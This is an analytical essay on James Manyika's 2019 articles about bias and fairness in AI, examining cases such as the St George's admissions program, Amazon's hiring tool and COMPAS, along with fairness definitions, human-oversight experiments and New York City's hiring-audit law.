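# James Manyika on bias in AI systems and fairness

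## The 2019 argument that AI can reduce human bias or spread it

James Manyika is a Zimbabwean-American technologist and business executive. He earned a doctorate in AI and robotics at Oxford, joined the consulting firm McKinsey in the 1990s and led its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, for 13 years before moving to Google as a senior vice president in 2022. In 2019, while still at McKinsey, he co-wrote two articles about bias in AI systems. Employers, courts and hospitals had begun to hand parts of their decisions to software that learns from past examples, and it was unclear whether this would make those decisions fairer. Manyika and his co-authors argued that AI can reduce the effect of human prejudice or spread it much further, that no single measure can settle what is fair, and that people have to decide when a system is fair enough to use.

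The articles grew out of a symposium hosted by DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit that DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, set up in October 2017. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that technology "is not value neutral" and that the people who build it must answer for its social effects. Manyika co-chaired the symposium's session on fairness with Silvia Chiappa, a DeepMind researcher. His prepared remarks became a paper, written with his McKinsey colleague Jake Silberg and published in June 2019 along with a shorter web version, McKinsey Global Institute's *Tackling bias in artificial intelligence (and in humans)*. In October, Manyika, Silberg and Brittany Presten, also of McKinsey, condensed the argument for executives in Harvard Business Review's *What do we do about the biases in AI?*, which ends with six steps for chief executives. The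 October article has less research and fewer examples, but its reasoning is better in one place, discussed below.

In the June paper, Manyika and Silberg use "bias" narrowly to mean systematic and unfair discrimination against individuals or groups. They don't mean any consistent error, as statisticians do, or a mere preference, as people sometimes do in everyday speech. They also warn that the absence of bias does not make a system fair. For example, a program could treat every group alike and still give nobody a reason for its decisions or a way to appeal them.

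### The London medical school

Both articles start with a case from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where staff member Geoffrey Franglen wrote a program to do the first screening of applications. He studied how the selection panel graded candidates and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the panel's, according to a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A Blot on the Profession* (1988). By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Each year as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants may have been denied an interview solely because of their sex or origin. In 1988 the UK's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination.

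The Harvard Business Review article gives the correlation as "90 to 95 percent accuracy", which is a different measure. Two sets of scores can be strongly correlated and still differ on candidates near the cut-off, where the decision is made. Franglen measured how closely the program matched the panel, whose prejudice it also copied, so neither figure shows how well it picked good doctors.

The June paper emphasizes, however, that St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools did. Twelve percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Manyika and Silberg infer that the program, though biased, was less biased than the people choosing students elsewhere.

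The figures don't support that inference because they leave out who applied. Two invented schools show why. Each has 100 places and 1,000 equally good applicants. At the first, 240 applicants have non-European names and the school admits 12 of them, or 5 percent, compared with nearly 12 percent of everyone else. At the second, only 50 applicants have non-European names and the school admits 5 of them, or 10 percent, the same rate as for everyone else. Minority students fill 12 percent of the places at the first school and 5 percent at the second, yet only the first discriminates. *A Blot on the Profession* gives the same caution and adds that nobody could obtain the applicant figures at the time. It calls the comparison with Westminster "more worrying than reassuring" because the comparison raised the question of what was happening at the other schools.

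McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, further objected that differences between schools don't prove discrimination unless someone shows that equally qualified applicants fared differently. They had the applicant data needed to test this. Among people who applied in 1981, they found that those with non-European surnames were less likely to get a place even after allowing for academic qualifications. For the newer study they followed 6,901 people who applied to the country's 28 medical schools in 1990. So discrimination probably reached well beyond St George's. It is still unknown whether it was worse elsewhere than under Franglen's program.

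By October, Manyika, Silberg and Presten had dropped the inference. They conclude only that going back to human decision-makers would not have solved the problem. This claim is weaker but sound, because the humans at St George's were the source of the bias, and showing that requires no comparison with other schools. But they kept the line about the school's higher share of non-European students, and a reader could easily draw the old conclusion from it.

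### How bias gets into a system

Franglen copied the panel's habits by hand, whereas a machine-learning system picks up such habits from training data, the past examples from which it learns to make predictions. Manyika and Silberg hold that the data are more often the source of bias than the algorithm is.

Amazon's hiring tool is their example of a system that learned bias from historical data. The McKinsey Global Institute version refers only to "a technology company"; the October article names Amazon. The account comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that drew on five people familiar with the project. From 2014 an Amazon team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down any résumé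 containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. The team neutralised the terms it had caught but could not rule out bias from others, and by the start of 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team.

Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the recruiting tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they looked at the recommendations. The October article's statement that Amazon "stopped using" it may therefore go too far. The tool also performed poorly, recommending unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources said its results were close to random by the end.

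A system can also go wrong because its training data include too few people from some groups. Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph of the face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that the products were wrong at most 0.8 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 percent of the time for darker-skinned women. An average over all faces would have hidden most of that gap. Manyika and his co-authors say the cause was "potentially" unrepresentative training data. They are right to hedge, because Buolamwini and Gebru tested the finished products and could not see the companies' training data.

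Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict, which more data would not have fixed in the next example. The June paper cites work by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which *Science* published that October as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American hospitals were using a commercial program to find the sickest patients for extra care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The assumption fails for Black patients because the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The program predicted costs well, so a test of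 its accuracy at that task would not have revealed the problem. This seems the most instructive of the four examples, and it is a pity that the version for executives omits it, since executives choose what to predict.

Users can add bias after a system goes live. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites that carried Google's advertisements. On the busier site, a name that suggested a Black person was 25 percent more likely to bring up an advertisement hinting at an arrest record, but "Dustin", a name chosen mostly by white parents, also drew such advertisements at least 81 percent of the time. According to the McKinsey Global Institute version, Sweeney hypothesised that the different wordings may have been shown equally often at first. If people clicked on the "arrest" wording more often after searching for Black-sounding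 names, the software would have learned to show it more often for those names. This is a plausible explanation for the disparity Sweeney documented, and it would fit the advertiser's defence that it had given Google the same text for whole groups of surnames.

### The case for using algorithms anyway

Unaided human judgment also has a poor record, so none of this is a reason to return to it. Manyika and Silberg quote the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee: "If you want the bias out, get the algorithms in." Employers offer interviews at different rates to candidates whose résumés are identical except for names that suggest different races. Some check applicants' credit histories, which can hurt minority groups, although nobody has firmly linked credit history to job performance. When people explain such decisions, they may lie or may not know what influenced them.

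Part of the argument is that outsiders can examine a program in ways they cannot examine a person. The Harvard Business Review article grants that deep learning models may be inscrutable but calls the human brain "the ultimate 'black box'". The best illustration comes from St George's itself, in an episode neither article mentions. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer there, saw an administrator, William Evans, running applications through the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier describes asking Evans to enter one candidate as male and Caucasian. The score was 19, good enough for an interview. Evans then changed the same candidate to female and non-Caucasian at Collier's request, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. Nobody can run this test on a selection panel, because the panel would remember the candidate from the first meeting.

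But the program could have been tested that way for years. A senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised the alarm internally in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Collier had written four letters to the dean about how the school selected students and got one reply, which did not address his concerns. An algorithm is easier to inspect than a person's memory, but someone still needs access to it and has to want to inspect it.

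The rest of the argument concerns results, and its strongest evidence is a study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision is supposed to depend on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers took records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and trained a model to make that prediction from the case file, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. They then simulated a policy of ranking defendants by predicted risk and jailing the riskiest first. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail as under the judges. With crime held at the judges' level, the policy jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people. "Crime" in these figures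 chiefly means failing to turn up in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Violent crime fell as well, and Kleinberg and colleagues report that, with the right choice of rule, a policy can secure these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

These effects are very large, but they are hard to measure because no one finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The records show outcomes only for people whom judges released, and judges may have jailed others for good reasons that were never recorded, such as their behaviour in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using the fact that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose additional people from that group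 to jail, until the number jailed matched that of a strict judge. The remaining crime was lower than under the strict judges. That comparison is quite convincing. The headline percentages are less certain because they come from re-ranking everyone, including people whose behaviour the researchers had to estimate. All the results came from simulations, and no judge received the model's advice.

Later work supports the idea that judges' decisions could be improved. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* in Courthouse News.

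### Why prediction is no filter against bias

One claim in the case for algorithms does not hold up. According to the Harvard Business Review article, a model that learns from data will ignore any variable that does not help it predict the outcome, at least within the data it has. The McKinsey Global Institute version has nearly the same claim. The idea behind it is reasonable. A manager may dislike an applicant's accent, but if accent has no bearing on job performance, a model trained on good records of that performance should give it no weight.

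But the variables that raise concerns about bias do predict outcomes. A proxy variable is a piece of data that carries information about something else, as the word "women's" on a résumé carries information about the applicant's sex. If an employer has mostly hired men, that word does predict who got hired, and a model that discarded it would predict the employer's past decisions less accurately. At St George's, a foreign surname predicted the panel's grading because the panel was prejudiced. A system that predicts such decisions more accurately also reproduces their discrimination more closely. Manyika and his co-authors partly concede this a few paragraphs earlier, where they note that training data can reflect old inequities even after race or sex is removed.

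One might hope that the problem goes away when the model predicts something people really do, such as missing a court date, in place of another person's opinion of them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, tested this, again on New York bail cases, with a machine-learning model that received no information about race or ethnicity. They asked whether the model would recommend release equally often for white and Black defendants who posed the same actual risk. Their measure adds up two gaps:

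Δ = (gap among those who would behave if released) × (1 − m) + (gap among those who would not) × m

Each gap is the white release rate minus the Black release rate, and m is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. A Δ of zero means no discrimination in this sense. Nobody observes how jailed defendants would have behaved, so Arnold and colleagues looked at how misconduct among released defendants changes from strict judges to lenient ones, and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases nearly everyone.

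When the model was set to release 73 percent of defendants, the city's average, Δ was 8 percentage points in favour of white defendants. That gap made up 77 percent of the total racial difference in the model's recommendations, so differences in actual risk explain little of that difference. A simpler formula, similar to a risk-assessment tool that many courts use, did about as badly. The extrapolation to an imaginary judge is a debatable assumption, but it would have to be badly wrong to account for the whole 8-point gap.

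This does not contradict the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, because they compared a model with judges, while Arnold and colleagues compared how a model treated white and Black defendants. A court could adopt such a model and jail fewer people of every race without a rise in crime, yet still release white defendants more readily than Black defendants who are no more dangerous.

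## Why measures of fairness conflict, and what technical fixes can do

Arnold and colleagues judged their bail model by one measure of discrimination, and anyone who prefers another measure could reject their conclusion. Roughly this happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The Harvard Business Review article cites COMPAS as a case of bias, but it better illustrates the article's later point that different definitions of fairness "usually cannot be satisfied at the same time".

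### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the investigative news site ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the tool had flagged 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, and 23 percent of the white defendants who did not. These figures are false positive rates, the
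share of people without the predicted outcome who are wrongly flagged as having it. COMPAS also missed 48 percent of the white defendants who did reoffend, and 28 percent of the Black defendants who did.

The October article says that COMPAS mislabelled people as "high risk", but ProPublica counted medium scores as well. Including them did not exaggerate the disparity, because when ProPublica counted only the top category, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

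Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a positive prediction is right equally often in every group. ProPublica's own tables roughly support this. Among the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants went on to reoffend.

Both sides used flawed data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had dropped non-reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a two-year follow-up but kept reoffenders with equally recent scores. As a result, the dataset of 7,214 people included 998 too many reoffenders.

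| | Black, ProPublica | White, ProPublica | Black, Barenstein | White, Barenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders the tool missed | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. So ProPublica's main finding holds despite its mistake. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, since the gap in the bottom row grows from 4 points to 6, and nearly half of the people COMPAS flagged did not reoffend.

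### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had their sums broadly right. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Let PPV be the tool's precision, the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and TPR its detection rate, the share of reoffenders it flags. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

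FPR = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) used this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same precision for both, its false positive rate and detection rate cannot both be the same across the groups.

A tool that predicts reoffending could have a precision and a detection rate of 60 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 500 people, 300 rightly and 200 wrongly, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40 percent. In group B, 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 200 people, 120 rightly and 80 wrongly, so the false positive rate is 80 out of 800, or 10 percent. People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

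The tool's owner could cut group A's rate to 10 percent and keep the precision at 60 percent. But the tool could then flag only 125 people in group A. It would catch 75 of that group's 500 reoffenders, or 15 percent, while still catching 60 percent in group B.

This arithmetic accounts for most of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same precision and detection rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27 percent on ProPublica's figures, against 45 percent for Black defendants, because a smaller share of white defendants reoffended.

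Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores expressed as probabilities. Their first condition is that, in each group, 30 percent of people with a score of 30 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

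The conflict shrinks as the groups' base rates converge. If 450 people in group B reoffended instead of 200, its false positive rate would be about 33 percent, much closer to group A's 40 percent. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show that meeting all three fairness conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so human judges face the same limit.

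The base rate itself is suspect, though, because ProPublica, like the tool's developer, counted new arrests, and arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), which the June paper cites, argues that the choice of measure should depend on what unfairness the training data already contain. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) goes further and calls both sides' criteria inappropriate for COMPAS, because the ways race affects the data are themselves questionable. That criticism of both sides is fair, since equalising errors against a biased record of who reoffended leaves the record just as biased.

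### One threshold or several

The June paper concludes that a universal definition of fairness will probably never be possible and that different uses will need different measures. The proofs don't establish this, because they show only that several attractive conditions cannot all be met at once, and one of those conditions could still be the right one everywhere. The better argument for Manyika and Silberg's conclusion is that the harm from each kind of error depends on what happens to the people a tool flags.

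Chouldechova works this out for a simple policy in which flagged defendants get a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag in Broward County added ten months in custody, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two months longer in custody, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and in those cases missing someone may do more damage than a false alarm.

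The June paper also reports that experts disagree about how to set decision thresholds. Some favour different thresholds for different groups, particularly if the variables behind the score may be biased. Others think a single threshold is fairer to everyone. In the COMPAS case, a higher threshold for Black defendants would lower their false positive rate, but a court would then treat two people with the same score differently because of race.

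The case for using one threshold is strong when a score of 7 means the same risk in both groups. It is weaker if heavier policing has inflated one group's scores, because a 7 in that group may then reflect less actual offending. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether to trust the data, which no fairness formula can settle. Some of it would remain even with perfect data, because people also disagree about whether equal error rates across groups matter more than treating people with the same score the same way.

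### Where engineers can intervene

Engineers can alter the training data to weaken the link between the outcome and the sensitive attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which a decision should not improperly depend. They can add a fairness requirement to the training, or train a second model to predict the sensitive attribute and penalise the first model whenever the prediction is correct. They can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its predictions afterwards, for example by using separate thresholds.

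Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, give an example of changing the outputs. Their procedure measures how far each person's score is above or below their own group's average, in units of that group's spread, and then places the person equally far from the overall average. This preserves everyone's rank within their own group. If one group averages 60 and another 50, with the same spread and an overall average of 55, then a 65 in the first group and a 55 in the second both become 60.

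The October article says that such techniques "ensure" that systems can meet fairness definitions. The techniques can often make a system meet a chosen definition, but none can make it meet definitions that the impossibility results show to be incompatible. For example, the rescaling described above equalises average scores. If the groups' base rates differ, the same score then corresponds to different risks in different groups, which predictive parity was meant to prevent.

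### Counterfactual fairness

The measures discussed so far are forms of group fairness, which requires predictions, errors or outcomes to be equal across groups. Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly, but leaves open who counts as similar. Manyika, Silberg and Presten single out counterfactual fairness, which offers an answer by comparing each person with an imagined version of themselves with a different sensitive attribute.

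Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as follows. A is the sensitive attribute, X everything else on record about the person, U the background factors that nobody observes, and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is fair if, for every possible outcome y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ with A set to a, given X = x and A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′, given X = x and A = a)

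where each side is the probability that Ŷ equals y. Both sides concern the same person, with the actual record x and the actual attribute a. To compute the right-hand side, an analyst uses the record to estimate the background factors, changes the attribute, and then works out what the rest of the record and the prediction would have been.

Their example of a car insurer shows why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough. In it, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges people of that race. A counterfactually fair insurer would estimate each driver's aggressiveness, which requires knowing that a red car is weaker evidence of aggressiveness for drivers of that race.

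Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They assumed that a hidden quantity, "knowledge", affects all three measures and that race and sex distort them. Predicting from estimated knowledge alone was modestly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929, against 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. A version with stronger assumptions reduced the error to 0.918.

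The method can also resolve the conflict over COMPAS. It replaces the recorded outcome with an estimate of the part that the sensitive attribute did not cause. That part has the same distribution in every group, so base rates are equal by construction and the exception to the conflict applies. This works only if the analyst has identified the causes correctly.

The October article therefore goes too far when it says that counterfactual fairness "ensures" equal decisions in the imagined world. The June paper is more careful, noting that the method needs hypotheses about causes. Kusner and colleagues call these assumptions "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. When they tested ordinary models for counterfactual unfairness, they generated the imagined students from their own assumed model. The guarantee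 applies only to that model, which real students may not fit.

### Fair and unfair paths

Requiring that sex make no difference can be too strict. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of women. The gap largely vanished within departments. It arose mainly because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, treat the effect of sex through department choice as fair and any direct effect on admission as unfair. A decision is then fair if it would have been the same had the applicant's sex differed along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that this definition coincides with the original one if every path counts as unfair.

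Chiappa and Gillam correct a variable that carries an unfair influence, whereas earlier methods discarded it or averaged over it. Suppose a model estimates that prejudice lowers women's interview marks by 5 points. The system adds 5 points to each woman's mark and keeps whatever else the interview revealed about her. This seems better than discarding the interview.

The October article uses the same university example to explain Chiappa's work, in which sex should not affect admission to a given department, though overall admission rates for men and women may still differ. But someone has to decide whether department choice is a fair path, since the software works with either answer, and that decision is open to dispute. The path looks less fair if a university gives fewer places to subjects that women prefer, or if teachers steer girls away from mathematics.

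According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), most discussions of the Berkeley figures in the fairness literature also assume that nothing unobserved affects both department choice and admission. Academic preparation could easily affect both. If only unusually well-prepared women applied to a department, equal admission rates there could hide discrimination, because those women should have been admitted at a higher rate than the men.

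### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to using causal models to assess fairness. Such models assume that an analyst can alter one link and leave the others intact. A diagram of Berkeley admissions therefore represents sex as a bodily trait that exists on its own and causes things such as department choice. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, and that removing them leaves something other than the social category that makes sex discrimination wrong.

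Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and treat a change of race as shorthand for many narrower changes, some of them testable. The résumé experiments, for instance, change only the race an employer perceives, and Collier's test at St George's worked in the same way. Their reply is good but incomplete, because neither kind of test shows what schooling or grades the applicant would have had if they had grown up as a person of a different race or sex, which the full method requires. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that analysts must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the real one.

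### Does it reduce to equal outcomes?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue on mathematical grounds that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity, the much simpler requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. If changing a person's group never changes that person's prediction, and background factors are distributed alike in all groups, then averaging over everyone gives each group the same distribution of predictions. On several datasets, two simple methods aimed at demographic parity beat three existing counterfactual methods on fairness, accuracy and computing time.

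Their argument in the other direction is much weaker. They take any system that satisfies demographic parity, relabel its prediction as the hidden background factor, and declare the result counterfactually fair. This works only because they are free to invent the causal model. Suppose sex has no effect on preparation, and a school admits the better-prepared half of its male applicants and the worse-prepared half of its female applicants. It admits half of each sex, so demographic parity holds, but every applicant would have got the opposite result if they had been the other sex.

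Ricardo Silva, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva accepts that a strict version of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, but not the converse, and objects that the claim of equivalence leaves out path-specific versions. Silva's argument is the stronger one, but the implication Silva accepts still matters to the executives whom the October article addresses. A company that adopted the strict version would be committing itself to equal selection rates across groups, which the article does not mention.

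### Language models

These definitions fit language models only in some uses. They require a defined decision, and those based on error rates also require an outcome that later shows whether the decision was right. A chatbot that drafts a reference letter provides neither, so it has no false positive rate to equalise. If an employer uses the same model to sort applicants into "interview" and "reject", the error rates become meaningful and the impossibility results apply. Changing the name in the prompt is then an easy counterfactual test, but like the résumé experiments, it changes only the name and not the applicant's history.

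## The six recommendations and how they have held up

An engineer can measure how much more often a system selects men than women, but the measurement does not tell anyone whether the gap is small enough to accept. Manyika, Silberg and Presten start their advice to executives from this point. They write in the Harvard Business Review article that technical work alone cannot settle when a system is fair enough to release, or where fully automated decisions should be allowed at all. These questions, they say, also need ethicists, social scientists and scholars from the humanities. That tells a company whom to consult, but not how those people should reach an answer. The article then gives chief executives six steps:

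1. Keep up with the research, through bodies such as the AI Now Institute and the Partnership on AI.
2. Set up processes that reduce bias, using technical tools, "red teams" (staff who try to make a system fail) and outside audits.
3. Discuss human bias on the basis of facts, for example by running an algorithm beside human decision-makers and comparing the results.
4. Work out how people and machines can reduce bias together, including "human-in-the-loop" arrangements, in which a system recommends and a person checks or chooses.
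5. Invest in bias research, provide more data while respecting privacy, and involve several disciplines.
6. Make the AI field more diverse.

### Holding people to the same standard

The advice about human bias rests on an argument in the June paper. People usually accept a human decision as fair because the deciders followed a proper procedure or because the group of deciders was suitably mixed. Manyika and Silberg treat both as stand-ins for fairness, because neither involves looking at the results. St George's had a procedure, and a senior committee approved Franglen's program without noticing that it marked down women. Now that companies test software for biased results, Manyika and Silberg ask why people should not be tested too.

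The October article proposes running an algorithm alongside human decision-makers and comparing their results. To find out why they differ, it suggests "explainability techniques", which try to identify what led a model to its answer. If the comparison exposes human bias, the company should change both its software and how its people work.

This is a good proposal, but a comparison only shows where the person and the program disagree, not which of them is wrong. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, just as the bail researchers never learned what jailed defendants would have done. The person also has to decide before seeing the program's answer, because otherwise they may copy it.

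### Does a human check remove the bias?

That risk is real. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three candidates from two white men, two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one clearly unqualified candidate, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. Names and club memberships signalled race, and separate raters had judged the other four candidates' work histories to be about equally good.

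Participants did the first round alone. In the other three they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés.

| AI advice | AI favoured white candidates | People chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
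| Complete bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants who thought the AI's advice was poor had only limited protection from its influence. They were still 44.6 percent less likely to prefer white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

The design probably exaggerates how far recruiters would follow a biased system. When four candidates are equally good, copying the AI doesn't lead to a worse hire, but a recruiter who saw it pass over a plainly better person might object. The participants were also recruited online and were not a sample of hiring professionals.

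The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

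About a third of them worked without AI. Another third used a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" system that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but followed neither closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory system they favoured men. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

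It is not clear why people relied on the AI so much more in one experiment than in the other. Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so participants had other grounds for choosing, and the participants had stated their own preferences beforehand. But biased advice pulled decisions toward the bias in both experiments, so a human check does not dependably filter it out.

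In a study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to measure unconscious associations, before they screened résumés. They were up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this only weakly supports the article's advice to confront people with facts about bias.

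### Would showing the system's confidence help?

The October article suggests telling people how confident an algorithm is in each recommendation, so they know how much weight to give it. Neither experiment tested this. Wilson and colleagues showed a recommendation with no measure of confidence. Gaudeul and colleagues showed grades for each applicant and each characteristic, which indicate how strongly the system prefers someone but not how likely it is to be right.

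The suggestion is sensible for ordinary mistakes, since a reviewer can spend more time on the uncertain cases. It should help much less with bias. A model trained on a prejudiced panel's decisions is most confident when the panel's decision is easy to predict. If Franglen's program had reported its confidence, the figure could have been very high for the rejection of a woman whom the panel would also have rejected. A reviewer who trusted that figure would have looked less carefully at her application.

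### Compulsory audits in New York

An audit covers many decisions at once, so it can catch a pattern that someone reviewing applications one by one would miss. New York City began requiring such audits in July 2023 under Local Law 144. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

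The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to measure the ratio but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and say the missing reports don't show that the other 373 employers were breaking the audit rule. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have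 put the report somewhere the students did not look, or done the audit and decided that publishing it was too risky.

Employers can also decide that the law does not cover them. It applies only if they rely on a tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score no more weight than a manager's opinion is exempt, even if the manager mostly agrees with the tool's recommendations. Following the article's advice to add a human reviewer can therefore exempt a system from the audit that the article also recommends.

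A later review by the New York State Comptroller suggests that some employers that disclosed nothing were violating the law. The city's enforcement department had trouble identifying violations, especially when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The department had found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17 potential violations, AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports. Those violations are unconfirmed, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though DCI sells bias audits and benefits from stricter enforcement.

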